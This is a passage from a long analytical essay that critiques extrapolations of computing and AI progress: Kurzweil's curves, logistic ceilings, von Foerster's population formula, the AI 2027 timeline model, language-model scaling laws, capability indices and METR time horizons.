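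Modern chips leave even more room for choice. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, the 2023 forum post whose list of chips appeared earlier, lists Nvidia's $1,600 RTX 4090 graphics card at 82.6 trillion operations per second, or 5.2 × 10¹³ for $1,000. A commenter pointed out that this is the card's speed on general-purpose arithmetic. On the 8-bit multiplications that neural networks use, the card reaches 1,321 trillion if it can skip certain multiplications by zero, or 8.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, which is sixteen times the listed figure. The post's number for the H100 already includes skipped multiplications, so counting both chips the same way shrinks the gap between Kurzweil's formula and the best 2023 hardware from about 80-fold to 13-fold.

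The price used to calculate "computing per dollar" is also uncertain. The post uses $30,603 for an H100, but another commenter argued that the chip cost only about $3,500 to make and that competition could bring the price down toward that. Using the manufacturing cost would raise the chip's computing per dollar almost ninefold. A former chip designer replied that such figures may omit testing and packaging, and that they exclude the research that keeps chips improving.

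Economists face a similar problem with personal computers, because a $1,000 machine does far more than a $1,000 machine did five years earlier. They estimate how much buyers pay for each feature, such as speed or memory, and then track the price of a fixed set of features. Tuomi used these quality-adjusted prices to argue that the cost of computing had not halved every 18 months. But he calculated the halving times incorrectly, treating a 41% yearly fall in price, for example, as a 41% yearly rise in computing per dollar. A price that falls 41% a year halves in 16 months. The table compares his halving times with the correct ones.

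| Desktop computers | Yearly fall in price | Halving time, according to Tuomi | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| 1995–2000, another method | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

With the correction, the first three rows support Kurzweil. Computing got cheaper at an accelerating pace, and by the late 1990s its price was halving in less than 18 months. In the last row, which uses different assumptions about what features are worth, prices fell about a third as fast over nearly the same years. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Pessimist*, took Tuomi's data to suggest a doubling time nearer three years, which is a possible reading but not the only one. A doubling time that long would delay Kurzweil's milestones considerably.

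Kurzweil generally responds to evidence about chips by saying that they are only the latest of five computing technologies. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he argues that pressure to find a new technology builds as the limits of the current one become apparent, just as transistors arrived when vacuum tubes could shrink no further. This argument answers Tuomi's transistor counts but not the price studies. A century-long trend in price-performance doesn't depend on how many transistors Intel used, but the price studies measure price-performance directly, and their results differ by a factor of almost three.

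### When the curve begins

Kurzweil's line bends upward if it starts in 1900 but downward if it starts in 1997. The former chip designer calculated from Wikipedia's list of record prices that computing per dollar improved a hundredfold in the six years from 1997 to 2003. The next hundredfold improvement took nine years and the one after that took eleven, so the doubling time lengthened from 11 months to 16 and then 20.

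The post's author prefers the long window because a short one covers a single technology, in this case graphics chips, and can miss the jump to the next. This reasoning is sound if a successor arrives on time, but neither window contains evidence about whether one will.

### Exponential or double exponential

The choice of formula matters even more. In the post, the author expects computing to become about 10 times cheaper from 2023 to 2030 if growth is exponential, and about 1,000 times cheaper if it is double exponential. The author fitted the double exponential by eye to Kurzweil's published curve and put its doubling time in 2023 at 0.93 years. If the doubling time stayed at 0.93 years, computing would become about 180 times cheaper by 2030. Kurzweil's formula, in which the doubling time shrinks, gives about 260 times, so 1,000 is too high even for his curve. The author called the figure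 approximate and guessed that the true gain would be at least 100 times.

Multiplying two exponentials gives another exponential, not a double exponential. If speed doubles every two years and price halves every two years, computing per dollar doubles every year, and the doubling time never shrinks. So when a commenter asked whether any theory favored a double exponential, the author's answer, that an exponential fall in prices combines with an exponential rise in speed, did not supply one. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, makes a related objection, that Kurzweil finds double exponentials only when he divides performance by price. If performance and price each follow an S-shaped curve, dividing one by the other can give growth slower than a plain exponential. A double exponential needs a growth rate that keeps rising, which Kurzweil derived from ever larger budgets for computing.

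Growth since 2023 has so far been closer to the slower forecast. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured, computing per dollar grows by a factor of 3.3 between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. A steady rise to tenfold by 2030 requires a factor of 2.7 over those three years, while Kurzweil's formula requires a factor of 10.

### A ceiling that the chart hides

Modis thinks both formulas are wrong because growth in nature always levels off. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, uses the logistic curve instead. If X is the current size, M the ceiling and r the early growth rate, then

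growth rate = r × (1 − X/M)

A logistic curve at 5% of its ceiling still has 95% of its early relative growth rate. The next table compares it with the exponential it resembled at the start.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate below the exponential's | Exponential's lead over the logistic | Growth still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 5% | 5% | 5.3% | 20-fold |
| 13% | 13% | 15% | 7.7-fold |
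| 50% | 50% | 100% | 2-fold |

On a logarithmic chart that fits 20 orders of magnitude into 20 centimeters, an exponential curve that is 5.3% above a logistic curve is about 0.2 millimeters higher. Few people would notice that gap among scattered data points. Yet the logistic curve will reach half its ceiling after 4.2 more of its early doubling times. If each of those were two years, its percentage growth rate would fall to half the original in under nine years.

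Modis also objects to R², the statistic Kurzweil prints on his exponential fits. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for, and it is high for almost anything that rises steadily over many orders of magnitude. Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve from a millionth of its ceiling to half of it, and is measured at intervals equal to its initial doubling time. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of those 21 measurements has an R² of 0.999, even though the percentage growth rate has halved by the last one.

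The logistic curve is just as easy to misuse, because its ceiling is hard to estimate before growth slows. Modis argued that once people experience a trend as explosive, it can grow by at most another factor of about 7 to 14. An exponential has no "knee", so this rule depends on when people happen to notice the growth. His own forecasts had mixed results. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population within ten years and stay there for some time, but well over half of the people there are now online.

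### The milestones that always accelerate

Kurzweil also argues from a longer history that begins with the origin of the universe. His "Countdown to Singularity" chart plots major events such as the first cells, language, farming and the computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that descends toward the present.

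Listing recent events in more detail is enough to produce such a line. Suppose that each event is half as old as the one before, so they happened 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago. An event of age *a* is followed by one of age *a*/2, so the gap between them is also *a*/2. On logarithmic axes, gap = *a*/2 is a straight line. Any other constant fraction gives a parallel line.

If a historian in the year 1000 had compiled a list with the same habit, dating events back from that year, the events would be different, but the ages and gaps would form the same line. Some irregularity in the list makes little difference on a chart that spans billions of years. The gap between an event and the next one also can't be larger than the first event's age, because the next event must happen before the present. Every point therefore lies on or below the diagonal where gap equals age.

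The line also places a singularity at the present. If the gaps between events are proportional to their age, the rate of events is proportional to one divided by age, a hyperbola that becomes infinite at age zero. Age zero is the year from which the chartmaker counts back, and nobody has estimated it from the events.

Kevin Drum, a journalist sympathetic to Kurzweil, reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book in the Washington Monthly (*The Singularity*, 2005) and pointed out that its chart stopped about 30 years before publication. He extended the line to the previous month and found that inventions as important as the computer should be arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly took the argument further in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium), observing that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

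Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that nobody can validly extend the line, because a logarithmic age axis cannot show the future. He said the chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past. A forecast needs a chart with ordinary calendar years on the horizontal axis, like the one in his book that shows how long the telephone, television and cell phone took to reach mass use. This is a good answer to Drum, but it means that the "Countdown to Singularity" chart cannot be used to predict when a singularity will happen.

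Even the more modest claim that change accelerated in the past depends on who chose the events. The chart would show a flat line if the listed events were evenly spaced, so it does show that they get closer together over time. But it cannot show whether this is because history accelerated or because the compilers were more interested in recent centuries.

Kurzweil presented 15 lists of milestones as independent support for the trend, but Modis, who had supplied the data, disagreed that they were independent. Modis had collected 14 of the lists, and he described one as his own guesses. Another, from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, came without dates, so Modis added them. He drew on the other 12 lists for both his guesses and Boyer's dates. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of 13 of the others. Only Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" ran from the Big Bang to the present with its own dates.

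Modis fitted a logistic curve to the same history and expected the next milestone in about 2033, 38 years after 1995. If exponential acceleration had continued, that milestone would have come in 2008, and by about 2020 new ones would have been arriving every six months. Nobody specified in advance what would count as a milestone, so these forecasts can't be scored fairly.

### An infinite population in November 2026

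In their 1960 article, von Foerster and colleagues also plotted history against the time remaining until a singularity, but they estimated the date of the singularity from their data. They assumed that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at keeping its members alive. The yearly growth rate therefore rises with the number of people. Solving the resulting equation and fitting it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, gave

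N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, so N becomes infinite. The formula typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7%, a good result for two thousand years of uncertain figures. The date was uncertain by 5.5 years either way, far too much to single out Friday, November 13. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, and the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula tongue-in-cheek.

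The table compares it with United Nations estimates of the actual population. The last column gives the growth rate that the formula requires in each year.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Growth required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
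| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

For more than thirty years the world had slightly more people than the formula predicted. Brad Willms observed in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway between the article's publication and its doomsday. But the growth rate had peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and was already falling. Population had grown faster than the formula predicted during the 1960s, so the total stayed above the prediction for decades despite the slowdown. Anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the formula was working long after its mechanism had stopped. About 8.3 billion people were alive on the predicted doomsday.

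The formula failed because people began having fewer children. Until then, more people had produced more food and better technology, which had allowed the population to grow still faster. From the 1960s on, prosperity no longer led to as many additional births. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this slowdown in population growth as the cancellation of a singularity.

Von Foerster and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. Their forecast applied only if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and they urged people to hold families to slightly more than two children. But the 5.5-year margin covered only the uncertainty within their formula, and the formula later stopped applying, which caused a much larger error.

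### The faster-than-exponential curve in "AI 2027"

A more recent dispute concerned a curve of the same kind. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. One of the models behind its dates extrapolated the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The model gave substantial weight, 45% in one author's original estimate, to growth faster than exponential. In that version, each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the one before.

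Shortening each doubling time by a small, constant percentage has a large effect. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the second takes four and a half months, and the total approaches 50 months without reaching it, however many doublings there are. The table shows how long a given amount of growth takes.

| Growth required | Constant doubling time of 5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
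|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 50 months | 33 months |
| 1 million-fold | 100 months | 44 months |
| 1 trillion-fold | 199 months | 49 months |

If every doubling takes the same time, overestimating today's ability by a factor of 1,000 would make the forecast more than four years too early. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the same error shifts the date by 11 months or less. The date therefore depends mainly on the assumed shrinkage in doubling time and hardly at all on how capable AI systems are now.

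In June 2025 the blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, attacked the reasoning behind this curve and its fit to past data. One heading in the critique, "Six stories that fit the data", fairly describes the problem with a short record. AI 2027's forecasters expected acceleration because they thought that moving from one-month to two-month tasks would take fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. That makes acceleration plausible, but it doesn't suggest 10% rather than 3% or 20%.

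The authors replied that publishing a flawed model exposes their reasoning to criticism and gives others something to improve. They also released an updated version, and titotal acknowledged that it fixed some problems but thought most of the objections still applied. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another blogger accepted much of the critique but still defended using such models to make decisions. This blogger had already set the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero when running the simulation.

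*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to how closely each side thinks a model must match the past, and judges that titotal sometimes demands too close a match. The standard can reasonably depend on how the model is used. Someone exploring what might happen can try a curve that the data permit, but someone who publishes a probability for a particular year needs evidence that favors that curve over its rivals.

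### How to expose a forced fit

Forecasters can test a formula by fitting it to the early part of a record and predicting the rest. The 2023 post claims that, at any time in the past century, an exponential forecast of computing a decade ahead would have been too low. The chip designer's figures contradict this. Extending the pace of 1997–2003 predicts a thousandfold gain from 2003 to 2012, but the actual gain was a hundredfold.

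Von Foerster and colleagues also tried a similar test. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures available in his day, could have predicted their doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The estimates converged, but von Foerster and colleagues chose the formula after seeing the whole record. Even a real forecast can succeed for decades before it fails, so checking the growth rate as well as the total gives earlier warning.

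Another safeguard is to fit rival formulas to the same data. Modis found that a logistic curve fits the growth of US economic output about three times better than Kurzweil's exponential, by a standard measure of misfit. Some of that advantage is automatic, because an exponential is a logistic curve with a ceiling too high to matter, so the logistic can never fit worse. A fair comparison has to penalize the logistic for its extra constant. When several formulas fit about equally well, the error range has to cover all their forecasts. For the 2023 post, that range is 10 to 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, or 10 to 260 times with its arithmetic corrected.

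Writing down a rule for choosing data before anyone sees the result prevents chartmakers from favoring points near the trend line. The chip industry's planners distinguish four dates for each chip: its first demonstration, its introduction to the market, volume production and when it is cheapest to make. The one-gigabit memory chip was demonstrated in 1997 and introduced in 1999, with volume production expected in 2003. Any of the four dates would do if a chartmaker used it for every chip. The rule should also fix the type of operation, the price used and whether the chart follows record holders or typical machines.

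Defenders of the long computing curve can reply that no such choice could have created it. By Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 bought 14.4 orders of magnitude more computing in 2000 than in 1900. A hundredfold error at one end would change the average doubling time only from 2.1 to 2.4 years. Relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits worked on different principles, so it would be a strange coincidence if each had just happened to take over in time to continue the trend. A common cause, such as competition among manufacturers or the use of each generation of computers to design the next, is a better explanation. This is good evidence for long-run exponential growth, and it justifies some confidence that engineers will find a successor to today's chips.

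It is much weaker evidence for acceleration. Suppose that computing per dollar doubled every four years until 1940, as Moravec found for mechanical calculators, and every 19 months after electronics arrived, consistent with the measurements AI Impacts compared. Those two straight lines give 48 doublings over the twentieth century, the same number as Kurzweil's formula. But from 2000 to 2049, the second line gives 31 more doublings and the formula gives 56, so under the formula $1,000 would buy more than 30 million times as much computing in 2049 as under the second line.

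## How much more capable does more compute make a machine?

We can use computing prices and an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict when machines will match human intelligence only if more computing reliably makes machines more capable. Moravec's evidence for that link came from robots, chess programs and software that could read print. Researchers now test it with something closer to a controlled experiment, training the same kind of language model at many sizes and recording how its errors shrink.

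### A formula for prediction error

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and perfect foresight would bring the loss to zero. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this error to the model's size, its data and its training compute. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind:

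L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in its training text. A/N^α is the error from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the error from having too little text. E is the error that would remain even with an infinite model and infinite text, because nobody can be certain how another person's sentence will continue. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

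DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. With constants from a later refit (E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366), its limited size accounts for 0.081 of the loss and its limited text for 0.075. Together these make up the avoidable loss, which is 0.157 before rounding. Adding E, the part that scaling can't remove, gives a total loss of 1.974. Making the model and the text each seven times larger would take 49 times the compute. That would halve the avoidable loss to 0.078, but the total loss would fall only 4%, to about 1.90.

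The table shows how much compute each further equal drop in loss takes from there, if the developer always divides it in the best way between model size and training text.

| Drop in loss | Avoidable error left | Compute, relative to the step before | Compute, relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.04 | 0.117 | 5 times | 5 times |
| Second 0.04 | 0.077 | 10 times | 54 times |
| Third 0.04 | 0.037 | 61 times | 3,300 times |
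| Fourth 0.04 | none | impossible | impossible |

Each halving of the avoidable error takes another 49-fold increase in compute. Error reductions of equal size therefore take more and more compute, until no amount can produce another. How much room for improvement remains depends on the unavoidable error, E, and nobody knows its true value for any body of text.

Researchers have already corrected the scaling laws twice. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, found that loss fell about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, over a range of more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to put most extra compute into model size, so that with ten times the compute, a model would be 5.5 times as large but train on only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The results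 of their model Chinchilla confirmed this, since it outperformed Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size trained with about the same compute.

In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data behind one of the 2022 paper's three methods and found that the published constants did not fit the data. With those constants, the best model for Chinchilla's compute budget would have had closer to 40 billion parameters than 70 billion. The published error margins were so narrow that DeepMind would have needed more than 600,000 training runs to justify them, and it had probably done fewer than 500. The refit, which supplies the constants used above, agrees with the paper's other two methods, so its advice to developers still holds. The smooth decline in loss is well established, but extending it far beyond the fitted models is riskier than the formula makes it look.

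### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan, now at Anthropic, points out that the loss does not depend on this second stage.

The second stage became much more important in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's charts showed scores on a mathematics competition rising roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, whether the compute was used for reinforcement learning or for working through each question. So extra compute could now raise ability without lowering the loss.

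*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report by 机器之心 on data that both companies recently released, gives figures that show how far loss and ability can diverge. The scores are from Anthropic's version of a capability index, which is explained two headings below. The two companies measure loss on different texts, so losses can be compared only within one company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
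|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, scored higher than GPT-4.5 with less pretraining compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI was short of chips, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining.

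In 2026 pretraining progress sped up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that gains in capability scores did not speed up as much, so a given drop in loss does not bring a fixed gain in ability. The faster fall in loss may be partly an artifact, because OpenAI used a small set of test text and a change in how models split text into tokens can alter the loss per token.

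The formula also doesn't identify which abilities will appear at a given loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still argues for tracking loss. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) treats most AI methods as ways of using what a model learned by predicting text. By his figures, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematics problems at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). He bases this forecast on experience rather than the scaling law, which has no term for mathematics.

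### Intelligence as a logarithm

In *Three Observations*, Altman gave a simpler rule, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". PC Gamer's *In a mere decade everyone on earth will be capable of accomplishing* quotes him as saying that these resources are chiefly training compute, data and the compute used to run the model.

If I is intelligence, C is compute and k is the gain from each tenfold increase, the rule is

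I = k × log₁₀ C

Suppose compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor of g every year, so that after t years C = C₀ × g^t. Then

I = k × log₁₀ C₀ + (k × log₁₀ g) × t

The first part is constant and the second grows in proportion to time, so exponential growth in compute gives only linear growth in intelligence. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which adds 0.70k to intelligence each year. If budgets stopped rising and developers relied only on the 49% yearly improvement in price-performance, the gain would be 0.17k a year, about a quarter as much. For intelligence to grow exponentially under this rule, compute would have to grow as a double exponential, as it does in Kurzweil's formula.

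Chess programs follow a line of this kind. *The Curve of Capability*, an online essay, reports that each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points over a surprisingly wide range. Moravec's history of computer chess allows a rough estimate of that number. Search grew ten-million-fold between 1956 and 1997, or about 23 doublings. If programs rose from a beginner's rating of 800 points to about 2,800, near Kasparov's rating, they gained about 86 points per doubling. Some of that gain came from better programs, so doubling the hardware alone added less. A player rated 86 points above an opponent can expect to score 62% against them, counting each draw as half a win.

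Two other cases in the essay don't fit so well. In the 1990s the strongest programs for the board game Go relied on hand-written knowledge, and some gained nothing from a faster processor. Go programs began to improve with each doubling of computing power only after programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible games. In the second case, our ancestors went from a minor place in nature to dominating it while their brains roughly tripled in size, which is fewer than two doublings, over five or six million years. The essay's explanation is that apes already had excellent perception, movement and social skills and lacked only symbolic thought. A modest gain in hardware can therefore have a very large effect if it supplies the one missing ability.

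Altman expects steady gains in intelligence to have very large effects too. His third observation, as quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, is that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". He concludes that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

Whether that follows depends on how fast value rises relative to cost. Suppose each step of intelligence takes ten times the resources of the last. If each step is worth more than ten times the one before, investors should keep paying. If it is worth only three times as much, each step returns less per dollar, and spending will eventually stop even though intelligence could still rise. Altman's claim implies that value rises faster than cost, but he offers no measurement of what a step is worth.

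Falling costs help Altman's argument. He estimates that the price of using a given level of AI drops tenfold every year, and Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly* quotes his example of a 150-fold fall in the price per token from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. That figure seems to be for GPT-4o mini instead. OpenAI first charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4. GPT-4o launched at $5 and $15, a fall of only four to six times, while GPT-4o mini cost 15 and 60 cents, which matches a 150-fold fall. Epoch AI's capability index rates the mini model level with the original GPT-4, so his broader point still holds.

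### The problem of units

To test whether intelligence equals the logarithm of compute, we have to choose a unit of intelligence, and there is no natural one. The scaling law shows how much the choice matters. Here are three descriptions of the same improvement, starting from Chinchilla.

| Compute | Loss | Times the avoidable error has fallen by a third | One divided by the avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
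| Chinchilla's | 1.974 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 10 times | 1.921 | 1 | 9.6 |
| 100 times | 1.886 | 2 | 14.5 |
| 1,000 times | 1.863 | 3 | 21.8 |

Progress appears to slow when plotted as loss. The third column rises in a straight line, as Altman's rule requires. The last column grows by half at every step, so it grows exponentially over time if compute does. A reader can calculate any column from any other, so no experiment could show that one of them is the true measure of intelligence.

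Chess has the same ambiguity. At 86 points per doubling of compute, ten doublings give a lead of 860 points, while the stronger player's odds rise from 1.6 to 1 after one doubling to about 140 to 1 after ten. Ratings rise in a straight line because Arpad Elo, who devised them, used what amounts to a logarithm of the odds. Chess players, at least, care about the odds of winning. But most work has no opponent, and a program that beats another in 99% of coding contests is not 99 times as useful.

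**The Epoch Capabilities Index.** A single test is a poor ruler, because models soon reach its maximum score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, combines many tests on one scale, and Epoch AI's index uses this method. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

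The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI reported in September 2026, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not use reasoning. The progress since 2024 looks like a straight line, but the formula permits another reading. Write S for e^C and T for e^D, and it becomes

expected score = S^s / (S^s + T^s)

This version predicts the same score as the original for every model on every test. But when C rises by a fixed amount each year, S grows by a fixed factor, so someone who called S "capability" would report exponential progress from the same data.

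Test conditions also affect the scores. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 scores 169.9 on the company's version of the index and 162.5 on Epoch AI's, a difference equal to about half a year of progress. Anthropic tests its own models in their best internal setup, which probably explains some of the gap. The choice of tests matters too, because people write new ones to challenge current models, and a run of unusually hard or narrow tests could bend the trend line.

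METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, where length is the time skilled people need to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve of the model's success against the logarithm of the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

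METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3 times a year. A later update, covered in *METR time horizons now 10x year*, found that the horizon doubled about every 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, or grew roughly tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a smaller change in METR's data, a 40% acceleration in October 2024, and a 90% acceleration in Epoch AI's own index in April 2024. More frequent model releases can account for part of such a change, because they make a chart of record holders climb sooner. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* draws straight lines between successive record holders to remove this effect, and reaches the same broad conclusions.

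The same improvement can look much larger on METR's measure than on Epoch AI's index. METR estimated a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and initially about fourteen and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. That increase of about nine and a half hours was larger than all earlier AI progress measured in hours. On Epoch AI's index, the score rose 5 points, from 150 to 155, which is about four months of progress at the usual pace.

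The charts are compatible because METR fits its curve to the logarithm of task length, so a steady rise in underlying ability appears as repeated doublings of the horizon. At recent rates, a 14-point rise in the index corresponds to a roughly tenfold increase in the horizon. The exponential horizon and the straight-line index should therefore be interpreted the same way, whether as evidence of explosive progress or as reassurance.

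Hours do have a practical meaning that index points lack, but the horizon has weaknesses of its own:

- METR has few very long tasks, so its estimates for the best models are imprecise. Its initial 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 6 to 98 hours.
- A coin-flip chance of success is too low for much paid work. When METR required 80% success in its original study, the horizons were about five times shorter.
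- The tasks are mostly self-contained, and a program can usually score them. An employee's work often depends on colleagues, vague goals and knowledge of earlier projects.
- The people METR timed were often new to the material, and someone who already knew a project would finish sooner. That makes a task seem longer than it would be for its usual worker.

For these reasons a five-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace any five hours of an employee's week.

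### Getting more from the same compute

Compute is only one of the inputs that have changed, and a plot of computer speed alone can miss the main cause of an advance. In 1977, cryptographers challenged the public to factor RSA-129, a 129-digit number. A commenter on *The Curve of Capability* recalls estimates that this would take quadrillions of years, or centuries if computers kept improving at the usual rate. Volunteers factored it in 1994, largely because mathematicians had found better algorithms.

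Kaplan argues that something similar has happened in AI, where recent growth in capability has come mostly from algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research.

His disclosure that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than that does not rule out that the largest ones, such as those in the Fable series, used more, as Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A model's final training run can therefore use little compute even if working out how to train it took a great deal.

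Algorithmic efficiency is the usual name for this kind of progress. If a new method reaches a given level of performance with a sixth of the compute, efficiency has risen sixfold. Published estimates differ widely:

| Estimate | Period | Yearly gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | 3 times | Pretraining |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Recent frontier models | 6 times | Scores on many tests |
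| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | Catching up with an existing level |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 1.9 times | Small training experiments |

The sixfold figure comes from a statistical comparison of frontier models. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the longer paper, explains that the comparison separates the rise in capability into a part associated with training compute and a part associated with better software. For example, using round numbers, suppose that in a year compute grows fivefold, software efficiency grows sixfold and the capability index rises 14 points. Multiplying the two growth rates gives a 30-fold increase, or 1.48 factors of ten, so each factor of ten corresponds to about 9.5 points. Compute then contributes 6.6 points a year and efficiency 7.4.

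The calculation depends on outside estimates of how much compute each model used. If outsiders have overestimated the growth in Anthropic's training compute, they have probably underestimated its algorithmic progress. In the extreme case where compute had not grown at all, and if a factor of ten is still worth 9.5 points, efficiency would have had to grow 30-fold to produce the same 14-point gain. Compute has also risen over time for years, which makes it hard for any statistical method to separate the effect of compute from that of time.

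MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead takes the least training compute any model has used to reach each level of ability and measures how fast that minimum falls. A commenter on the essay's forum version objected that the result is driven by a few models that used compute inefficiently, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. If the first model to reach a level used far more compute than necessary, the next ones will look like a breakthrough. The figure is a poor estimate of how quickly the best methods improve, though it may still describe how quickly rivals can catch up.

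In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute and better models a 3.7-fold increase. These multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The experiment is cleaner than a comparison of commercial models whose details are secret, but it omits reinforcement learning and uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used for Chinchilla.

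### Why "effective compute" can become circular

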